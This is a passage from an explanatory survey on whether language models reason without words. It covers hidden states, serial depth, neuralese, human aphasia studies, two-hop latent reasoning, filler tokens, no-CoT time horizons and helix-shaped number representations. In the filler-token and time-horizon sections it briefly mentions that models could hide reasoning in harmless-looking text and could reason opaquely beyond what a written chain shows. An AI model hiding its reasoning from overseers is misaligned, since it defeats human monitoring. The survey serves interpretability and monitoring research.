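# Non-linguistic cognition in AI systems and how to study it

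## What counts as non-linguistic cognition in an AI system?

Non-linguistic cognition in an AI system is thinking that the system carries out in some medium other than words. The subject belongs partly to computer science and partly to a much older debate in philosophy and psychology about whether people think in language. It has become a practical question because large language models, the best-known AI systems, take in and produce text but do everything in between with long lists of numbers. Anyone who wants to know how a model reached an answer will naturally read the text it wrote while working towards it. How far that text can be trusted depends on how much of the model's thinking goes unwritten, and on whether the unwritten part could be put into words at all.

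### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. The model first converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of often thousands of numbers. Each layer uses this vector and information from earlier positions in the text to compute an update, which it adds to the vector before passing it on. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

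A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the choice of one token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 40,960 bits (16 per number), about 2,700 times as much. These figures are capacities, so they don't measure how much useful information a model stores.

The stack of layers also imposes a limit. A layer can build only on the layers below it, so a model with 80 layers can take at most 80 dependent layer-steps before it must commit to a token. A longer prompt does not help, because all its positions go through the same 80 layers side by side. This maximum number of dependent steps is the model's serial depth. Writing a token extends the chain: the token re-enters at the bottom of the stack, and all 80 layers can build on it. A hundred intermediate tokens therefore stretch the longest possible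 chain from 80 steps to about 8,000. That is one reason why a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, can help with hard problems. Later positions can also look up earlier hidden states, but only from a higher layer, so a result that first appears near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a token. (Some newer designs remove this restriction by feeding vectors back in or by repeating layers.)

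### Four meanings of "non-linguistic"

The phrase "non-linguistic" runs together at least four claims about a piece of reasoning. They need different evidence.

| Sense | Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | The model reaches its answer without writing the intermediate steps | The text it produced |
| In vector form | The working state is a list of numbers and not a string of words | The design of the network |
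| Language-neutral | The content does not depend on any particular human language | Comparing, and swapping, the states that the same question produces in different languages |
| Inexpressible | No description short enough for a person to use captures what the state contributes | A thorough search for such a description that fails, which is hard to make conclusive |

Suppose a model receives "47 + 38 =" and immediately answers "85", working roughly as a schoolchild does, by adding 7 and 8, keeping the 5 and carrying a 1 to the tens. (A real model may well use another method.) This work is unwritten and in vector form. It is probably language-neutral too, since the same state could be used to answer a question in French. But it can be fully expressed in words, as "seven and eight make fifteen, carry one", and the carry needs only one of the 40,960 bits in a hidden state.

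Being in vector form is the least informative of these properties, because every hidden state in a neural network is a vector, including the one from which a model is about to produce the word "the". A vector can encode a word, and some internal representations do seem closely tied to words. Language-neutrality is more informative, but if anything it is evidence against inexpressibility, because content that arises from both the French and the English version of a question is usually content that both languages have words for.

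The claim that some reasoning is inexpressible is the most interesting one and the hardest to support. It has to mean inexpressible in a reasonable length of text, since anyone could in principle read a vector's 2,560 numbers aloud. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model could follow lines of reasoning with no direct equivalent in language once it no longer has to convert its vectors into tokens from a finite vocabulary between steps. But removing that conversion guarantees only that the reasoning is unwritten. The model might still be doing something easy to put into words, such as adding seven and eight.

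### When hidden computation counts as cognition

For activity in a system's hidden states to count as thinking, a reasonable minimum is that some state represents something and later steps use it as a representation of that thing. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes human thought similarly, as knowledge of the world and reasoning over that knowledge, including making inferences and predictions. This minimum doesn't require consciousness, and a thermostat nearly meets it. It does exclude a model that has memorised that 2 + 2 is 4 and goes from question to answer with no intermediate step.

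The carried 1 is a better candidate. One of the two standard ways to look for it is to run the model on thousands of sums, record the hidden states and train a probe, a small model that predicts from those states whether the units add up to ten or more. If the probe does well on fresh sums, the hidden states contain that information. The model may still not use it, and may not even have worked it out, since a sufficiently powerful probe could pick up the digits 7 and 8 and add them itself.

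A stronger test is to intervene by changing the hidden state and seeing how the answer changes. In this case, the researcher would overwrite whatever seems to encode the carry with its value from a sum that has none, such as 41 + 38, and leave everything else alone. If the model really uses that part of its state as a carry, it should now answer 75 instead of 85. This specific mistake is much better evidence than a collapse into nonsense, which almost any damage could cause. The altered state is also wrong about the current sum, and being able to be wrong is part of what it means to represent something.

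### The origin of "neuralese"

The carry is easy to name because people invented carrying. Networks can also develop their own codes, informally called "neuralese", a name that comes from *Translating Neuralese* by Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017). They trained pairs of artificial agents to play cooperative games in which each agent could send the other a vector of 64 numbers. In one game, two simulated cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. In two others, a speaker had to tell a listener which of two colours or two birds was the target. The agents were given no code, but training shaped their messages along with the rest of their behaviour and produced a working protocol that no person could read.

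Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages, and here there were none. Nor could the three researchers simply pair an agent's message with whatever a person would say in the same position, since the person might be following a different strategy. They defined sameness of meaning through belief instead. Suppose the speaker sees *x<sub>a</sub>*, the listener sees *x<sub>b</sub>*, and the message is *z*. The listener's resulting belief about what the speaker sees is

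β(*z*, *x<sub>b</sub>*) = p(*x<sub>a</sub>* | *z*, *x<sub>b</sub>*).

A vector and a phrase mean the same thing if they produce the same belief in every context where they occur. To score a candidate phrase, Andreas and colleagues averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) over those contexts. The translation is the phrase with the lowest score. They also proved that, in an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, a rational listener who relies on a translation with a score of at most *D* loses at most √(2*D*) in expected reward.

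"Translating Neuralese" explains why it does not simply choose whichever phrase makes the listener act correctly. Such a translation can help people and machines work together smoothly while leaving the people with false beliefs about what the machine meant. In the paper's example, a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a shape. The speaker has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's language distinguishes only shapes with few sides from shapes with many. "Many" is the accurate translation, but "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever.

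Translation worked very well in the colour game, where a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with human descriptions. It worked less well in the driving game, where the simulated listener had to say which of two situations the sending agent was in. The listener was right 57% of the time with translated vectors and 50% with random translations, while another agent that read the vectors directly was right 85% of the time. The lost information may still be expressible in language, because the method could choose only among short phrases that people had used while playing, and a longer or newly composed sentence might have done better.

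The word now also covers reasoning that a single model carries out in its own vectors, without passing them to a second agent.

### Reasoning without language in people

Whether any mind can reason without language is partly an empirical question, and we have a good deal of evidence about humans. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* describes two opposed views. In the cognitive conception, language is at least partly the medium of thought, while in the communicative conception, it conveys thoughts that already exist in some other form.

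Fedorenko and colleagues defend the communicative conception. They start with the language network, a set of brain areas, typically in the left hemisphere, that respond to language whether people hear it, read it or see it signed. These areas respond more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to words than to nonsense syllables, so they handle both grammar and word meaning. Brain scans show that they respond little while people do arithmetic, follow computer code or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still do mathematics, plan, and reason about causes. Conversely, some genetic disorders impair reasoning but leave language close to normal.

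Brain scans and lesions complement each other much as probes and interventions do. Scans show which areas are active during a task, and lesions show which of them are not needed for it.

Formal logic had remained a gap in the evidence, even though a role for language had seemed especially plausible there. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, July 2026), an MIT-led study, applied both methods to it. In the main task, participants saw a short list of digits and its transformation, such as 5 7 becoming 7 5 7, and had to work out the rule (here, copy the last digit to the front). The study scanned 29 adults, with at least 17 on each reasoning task. The language network responded slightly more when people searched for a rule than when they applied one they had been told. This effect was statistically reliable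 but small, at 0.26 compared with 1.55 for reading sentences rather than nonwords.

The test of deduction compared easy syllogisms (if A then B; A; so B) with hard ones (if A then B; not B; so not A). Both kinds were presented as sentences, and the network responded strongly to both, as it would have to in order to parse them. Its response did not differ with the difficulty of the logic.

The two patients, S.A. and G.S., had extensive damage to the language areas and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. Both had marked trouble working out who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". But S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of finding the missing piece of a visual pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, roughly two standard deviations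 above the average for their ages.

Two patients are a small sample, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that reasoning is impossible without language. The evidence is weaker for deduction, because the patients could not attempt verbal syllogisms and the pattern test mixes deduction with guessing at rules. *Seeing inferences* helps a little. It reports that when people made simple deductions just by watching scenes, their brain activity closely resembled that seen in verbal reasoning. The proposed explanation is that the brain processes logical form the same way whether it is presented in words or in pictures.

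Some evidence suggests that reasoning does depend on language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes a larger group of patients who took a card-sorting test that requires finding unstated rules. Seventy per cent completed at least two sorting categories, but none of the patients with a severe language impairment did. Many who had mainly lost grammar did well, and the paper treats grammar and reasoning as independent. It questions whether reasoning is also independent of comprehension and word meaning. Kean and colleagues reply to findings of this kind that a stroke can damage neighbouring brain systems together, so both abilities can fail without depending on each other. That seems right, but the patient evidence for independence is still stronger for grammar than for word meaning, where the case relies more on brain scans.

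### The case for inner speech

Language may still contribute to thought. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that young children talk themselves through difficult tasks, and he argued that this talk gradually becomes silent inner speech, which adults continue to use. Jean Piaget had thought that the same talk did not develop into anything further. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, sides largely with Vygotsky. Drawing on the philosopher Andy Clark, he lists ways inner speech might help: labels aid memory and direct attention, sentences keep a plan steady, and putting a thought into words lets the thinker inspect and revise it. Buckner cites experiments in which adults had to repeat distractor sentences while orienting themselves. They got worse at combining the geometry of a space with other cues, as if repeating the sentences and combining the cues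 drew on the same resource. In *Inner Speech*, a review of the wider literature, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) also conclude that inner speech appears to have significant functions in cognition.

Kean and colleagues are not persuaded by the interference experiments. They point out that a fair test needs a second distracting task that is equally hard but not verbal, which many studies lack. Repeating syllables or words also tends to occupy areas for articulating and perceiving speech, which lie outside the language network. But they accept that people use words, digits and diagrams to offload intermediate results. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, since writing a step down or muttering it could help even if the step itself happened outside the language network.

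In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a rejoinder to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them. His argument draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, not new data. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and her colleagues were going too far.

Introspection won't settle whether a thought depends on language. According to *How Abstract (Non-embodied) Linguistic Representations Augment Cognitive Control*, inner speech may range gradually from full silent sentences to a condensed form of thinking that no longer feels like speech but still depends on language. The same caution applies to a language model, because the steps it doesn't write out may or may not be word-like.

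### What carries over to networks trained on text

Humans can draw inferences without using linguistic representations, but this does not show how any particular network reasons. Infants and many animals solve problems without language, and a child already has that kind of ability when it learns its first words. A model trained purely on text starts without it and acquires whatever reasoning it does by predicting words. S.A. and G.S. were native speakers of English before their injuries, so their cases don't show whether reasoning can be learned without language, and Kean and colleagues state that their study does not address the role of language in learning to reason. Children who grow up deaf without access to sign language are a closer comparison. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such children can still learn mathematics and build causal chains, with delays in some kinds of reasoning,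 but these children also have bodies and a physical world to learn from.

Some commentators have overlooked this difference. In the Chinese news article *MIT重磅发现：思维无需语言，AI该换脑了* ("Major MIT finding: thought needs no language, AI needs a new brain"), Huxiu (2026) took Kean and colleagues' result to mean that models trained only on language cannot reach general intelligence. But the researchers tested no AI system, and if thought and language can be separate in a brain, they might also be separate in a network trained only on language.

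A more careful version of the worry treats language models as models of the language network alone. The linguist Kyle Mahowald told The New York Times that he suspected chatbots were beginning to imitate that network while falling short on reasoning, and Buckner makes a similar proposal about "pure" language models such as GPT-3. Both were describing early systems, largely based on what those systems could and could not do. Performance alone does not show how a network organises its reasoning internally. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the split between language and logic follows from what the two tasks require of any system or is an accident of human evolution, and they suggest that studying artificial neural networks could now help answer this question.

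## How much can language models work out without writing anything down?

The simplest way to find out what a language model can work out without writing anything down is to ask it a question and have it answer immediately, with no written intermediate steps. If the model is right more often than guessing or memory would explain, it must have done some of the work in its hidden states. The researcher then adds steps to the questions, each depending on the result of the one before, and notes how many steps there are when the answers start to go wrong.

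It is hard to ensure that a model answers at once, because each token of output takes another pass through the network, and a model that replies with a sentence has had many passes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own experiments, which only capped the length of the reply. The cleanest tests accept a single token, such as a number or the letter of an option.

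### What a fixed stack of layers can compute

Theorists have made the limit on serial depth precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Circuits of constant depth can reproduce one pass through a transformer, however long the prompt. Their gates may take a majority vote over any number of inputs, and their size may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC<sup>0</sup>.

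Some easily stated problems probably lie outside this class. Suppose someone lists a series of shuffles of five cups and asks for the cups' final order. Theorists widely conjecture that no circuit in TC<sup>0</sup> can solve this for lists of every length. But a model that can write down the current order after each shuffle only has to handle one shuffle per pass. More generally, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth with *T* written steps can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can.

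He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers, most with four layers, on puzzles of this kind with 8 to 128 elements. Models that wrote a chain solved puzzles of every length, but could only guess when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without a chain solved only short lists, though those with more layers could solve longer ones.

The theorem is about lists that grow indefinitely, and it is less restrictive for the questions people actually ask. Instead of taking the shuffles one at a time, a network can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which gets through 1,000 shuffles in 10 rounds. 80 layers might be plenty for that. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that if depth grows even as slowly as the logarithm of the input's length, which repeating layers makes possible, transformers can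 solve problems that are probably outside TC<sup>0</sup>. So every fixed model has a limit on such tasks, but the theory doesn't specify what it is.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to quantify how much a model can work out without writing anything down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that a person can read. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T* steps for a text of *T* tokens, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to this bound. Each step is a tiny operation, such as adding two numbers, and nobody knows how many make one inference, so the measure is more useful for comparing designs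 than for predicting what a model can work out.

Training can also limit how many steps ahead a model plans, well before its number of layers does. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes models trained on planning problems that all needed the same number of steps, with feedback only on the final goal. These models discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but they fell well short of small transformers in another study. Those transformers had learned through a graded curriculum and could plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single pass.

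### Putting two facts together

The most studied test of silent reasoning is the two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To work this out, the model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A correct answer alone is weak evidence that the model took both steps, because the training data may have connected the song directly with Ono.

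Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by using made-up facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of linked facts about fictional people, such as: Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without a written intermediate step, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and the researchers tested whether the models could combine them.

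The models recalled the individual facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write Hay's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to fix this, and neither worked. They trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the upper ones, so that the lookups could happen in the right order. Separately, they rewarded the model for representing Hay in a middle layer.

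Models did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. Success with facts from the same document is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model always trained on the two facts together can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. The best evidence comes from mixing invented facts with real ones. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it had already learned who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with nearly zero when both facts were invented. It was right about 65% of the time when asked for the real-world fact alone. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was invented for the experiment, so no document could have supplied the answer and the model had to combine the facts, which it often failed to do.

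Balesni and colleagues suspect this is hard because the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output in the first fact but to respond to "Hay" as an input in the second. The output and input may be different vectors, in which case the second lookup cannot use the result of the first. Writing the name down solves the problem because the word then comes back in as an input. This does not explain why one real fact is enough to make a difference, but a later experiment supports the general idea. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built models that run their layers twice and pass the intermediate name to the second run in the same form as an incoming token. When trained only to give the answer, two of the three versions were almost perfect on questions that a standard transformer failed. When the researchers trained them to predict every token, as ordinary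 language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

More recent models do better on real facts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2026 that they could answer two-hop and even three-hop questions immediately. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his finding that Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of three-hop questions right without any of the help described below. Testing models on real facts again raises the possibility that they memorised the answers, although a three-hop combination is less likely to be on a web page.

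*ImplicitHop* (2026) tests combining facts separately from recalling them. With reasoning switched off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered questions that required following a chain of facts. The prompt supplied the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains. All the models were right at least 94% of the time for up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two were at chance. When the same models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though they knew every fact involved. Following links is evidently much easier than recalling each fact during a computation, roughly as the mismatch idea predicts.

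Language models need a lot of training even to connect two facts stated in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then introduced three more people and linked each to someone in the first group with the same birth year. When asked for the other three people's birth years, none of the models could reliably beat the 33% that guessing would score.

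### Filler tokens

A written step records a result and gives the model another position at which to compute. Filler tokens are dots, or a sequence like "1 2 3 4 5", placed between the question and the answer. They provide extra positions but record no results, since they are the same for every question.

Dots can still help because the model processes each one through all its layers, just as it does a word, and can bring in information from the question at each layer. The hidden states at a dot can therefore hold a partial result that the model looks up when it produces the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated this with a task called 3SUM. In a simplified version, the model has to decide whether any three of the numbers 3, 9, 8 and 4 add up to a multiple of ten. At one dot it can add 3 and 9, which gives a last digit of 2, and at other dots it can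 add the other pairs. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether the list has a number that completes the sum, and at the first dot it finds the 8. A small transformer with 34 million parameters solved the full task perfectly with dots and failed without them. On a second task it reached 94%.

The model computes all of these sums in parallel. Dots allow more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, because the next input is always another dot, whatever the model has worked out in its upper layers. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens therefore stays within TC<sup>0</sup>. Dots cannot replace a written record of the cups when the list of shuffles is long enough.

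In 2024, the idea that language models could benefit from filler tokens was mostly a theoretical possibility. The small transformer learned to use dots only after training on written solutions whose steps could run in parallel, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler. Greenblatt later found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, benefited without special training. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues found similar effects in two open models. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On small systems of equations, where each value depends on the previous one, its score rose from 31% to 61%.

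The last result is surprising, since dots should not help with serial work. Presumably the model already had enough layers for these short chains, and the extra positions let it use them more reliably. This fits what Brauer and colleagues found inside the model, where the intermediate values appeared at successive depths, as they do without filler, but were spread over many positions. The researchers also copied the stored states at the dots from one problem into another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the answer to the problem the states came from. So the model does use what it computes at the dots, but copying those states is usually not enough to transfer the answer.

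Filler can improve a model's answers without being used for hidden reasoning about the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended heavily on the filler. For the open model Qwen3-235B, the fillers that helped most with multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples made performance worse when it contained ten. In one test, the benefit remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. Those positions could not have been working on the problem, so they must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

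### From hops to minutes

Counting hops works only for questions made of hops. To compare very different tasks, Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured difficulty by how long a person takes, with pencil, paper and a calculator but no language model. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and blocked any reasoning before the answer. For each model they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

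*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

The horizon for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. Over the whole series, it doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in writing, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

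The three-minute estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from under one minute to 62 minutes. Part of the problem is the human times. Some came from existing data and some from small trials, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated those for the remaining benchmarks. The doubling time stayed much the same when the researchers kept only questions with measured times, which supports the trend more than the three-minute estimate. The researchers also measured each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens another model, o3-mini, needed to solve it. On that scale GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

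Ward and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Reasoning models do not usually answer instantly, so better prompting might bring out more, and a model could also learn to hide reasoning in harmless-looking text. These are good reasons to think models can do more silently than the test shows. But the test may also overstate how much reasoning they do. Some of the questions call for factual recall, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model may remember what a person would need ten minutes to work out. People are also slow at arithmetic that a network can do largely in parallel, so a problem that takes a person three minutes may require few steps that depend on one another.

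*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, puts the time horizon of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range is above the 7 minutes projected for 2028 from the earlier trend. However, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, which left too few failures to fit the curve. The direct calculation gave 2.5 hours with practically no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what evidence justified this assumption, the researchers replied that Astra does badly on some quite short puzzles, so it would surely fail at much longer ones. That is plausible, but the estimate then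 depends largely on the choice of imaginary tasks.

Estimates from mathematics alone avoid some of these problems. The follow-up cites a 30-minute estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, and its own competition problems give about 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes. The plain scores are more reliable than either estimate.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
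|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of links | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind grid patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. Filler still helped it, with 500 counting tokens raising its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. The small gains on sudoku and KenKen suggest that the improvement is uneven, which an average in minutes does not show.

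### Are the silent steps word-like?

A model could follow ten links correctly in at least two ways. It might go through the ten names in order, holding each in much the same state that it would use to write the name. Or it might combine neighbouring links, as with the shuffles, and hold states that mean something like "four links on from here", which no single word expresses. Both methods would give the right answer every time, so accuracy scores can't show which one the model uses.

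For the filler tasks, Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden states at the dots into the tokens they most resembled. The intermediate values were among the top two candidates in 35–85% of the examples, depending on the task and model. This suggests that the steps are word-like, but the researchers had chosen tasks whose intermediate values have names, and their method cannot detect anything that doesn't match the model's vocabulary. A more direct test would be to suppress the states that a model is disposed to put into words and see whether it can still find the answer.

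## Which representations inside language models are not words?

Converting a hidden state into the tokens it most resembles can only reveal words. To find other representations, researchers need some idea of what to look for. They usually pick a task that depends on a quantity or a layout, such as a sum, the length of a line or the position in a board game. They then examine the shape that the hidden states form as that quantity or layout varies, and alter the hidden states to test whether the model uses that shape.

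### Numbers on circles

Addition is the most thoroughly studied case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also recorded GPT-J's hidden states for single numbers and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating patterns. The strongest patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

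A pattern that repeats every ten numbers amounts to a clock face with ten hours. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all sit at the same place on it, so the position gives the last digit. A circle with period 2 separates odd from even. The hidden states also have a direction that rises steadily with the number, and a circle plus a rising line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. The full formula for a number *a* is

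helix(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*),

where *B*(*a*) lists nine values (*a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100) and the matrix *C* places them in the hidden state.

Adding 8 and 6 on the circle with period 10 gives 4, the last digit of 14. Each step is 36°, so 8 lies at 288° and 6 at 216°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 28.8° and 21.6°, and they add up to 50.4°, the position of 14.

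A network holds a position on a circle as two coordinates, not as an angle, so it has to add angles indirectly. One way is the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For 8 and 6 on the ten-stop circle, this gives 0.309 × (−0.809) − (−0.951) × (−0.588) = −0.809, the cosine of 144°.

The largest circle could in principle be enough on its own, but its neighbouring numbers are so close together that a little noise would turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle with period 2, 13 and 15 are on the opposite side from 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J could instead be adding along a straight line fitted to its number states. The line fitted almost perfectly, but for answers below 100, adding along it gave the correct sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was correct more than 80% of the time.

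To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced the hidden state at the first number with the helix's approximation of the state for another number. They measured how much the model's score for the new answer rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 8.34 with the full real state for the other number, by 7.21 with the helix, and by only 3.09 with a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

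Further tests suggested that layers 9 to 14 mostly bring the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices. "Added by rotation" therefore describes the operation's inputs and output, and the trigonometric identity is only their guess about how it works. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama.

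GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. When it gave a wrong number, the number was off by exactly ten more than 70% of the time. Failed carrying would be the obvious explanation, but answers that were ten too low were no more common when the units added up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead blame the last stage, where the model reads the answer off the helix and the ten-stop circle cannot tell 4 from 14. (Larger sums may fail differently. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which ten-digit additions come out wrong by one, because noise pushes a hidden carry signal over a digit boundary.)

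### A circle the model doesn't turn

Language models also arrange the months of the year in a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding numbers, rather than by turning this circle halfway round. It treats August as 8, adds 6 on the number circles to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

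The main evidence comes from moving part of the hidden state between tasks. When the researchers copied this part from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or occasionally 114. When they copied it from questions the model had got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the model gave the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to find the month. The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but a circle of months for the answer appeared at the last position only from about layer 22.

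So a model can contain a geometric arrangement and carry out a related calculation without using it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a second reason not to rely on shape alone. They found the familiar patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. But a simple probe could read a number's last digit with good accuracy from the transformer's number vectors, while it did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

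Even where circles matter, they may be only part of the mechanism. In small models trained on artificial modular arithmetic, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that five Fourier components were both necessary and sufficient for the solution. Large models are more complicated. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to move its number states closer to ideal circles, without grading its answers. Its accuracy on month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that differed most between the two models recovered most of the gain, so training on the circles had evidently also changed something else that improved accuracy.

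The circles account for even less in Google's Gemma 4 12B. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identifies 22 directions in the model's hidden states that control the answer to a sum. Swapping only the 11 most circle-like directions produced 23% of the effect of swapping all 22, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B.

Juan and colleagues also asked whether these states hold a whole number or only the next digit the model will write. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and its output layer uses only 9 dimensions to choose between digits. The other 13 dimensions still carried the number. When the answer was 52 and the researchers replaced those 13 dimensions with the ones from a sum whose answer was 57, the model usually still wrote 5 first but then wrote 7. The second digit changed to match in 77.6% of such cases. The model had computed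 the entire number before writing the first digit, so these states do more than prepare the next token.

### Counting characters without seeing them

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies a quantity that isn't written in the text, the number of characters so far in the current line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains.

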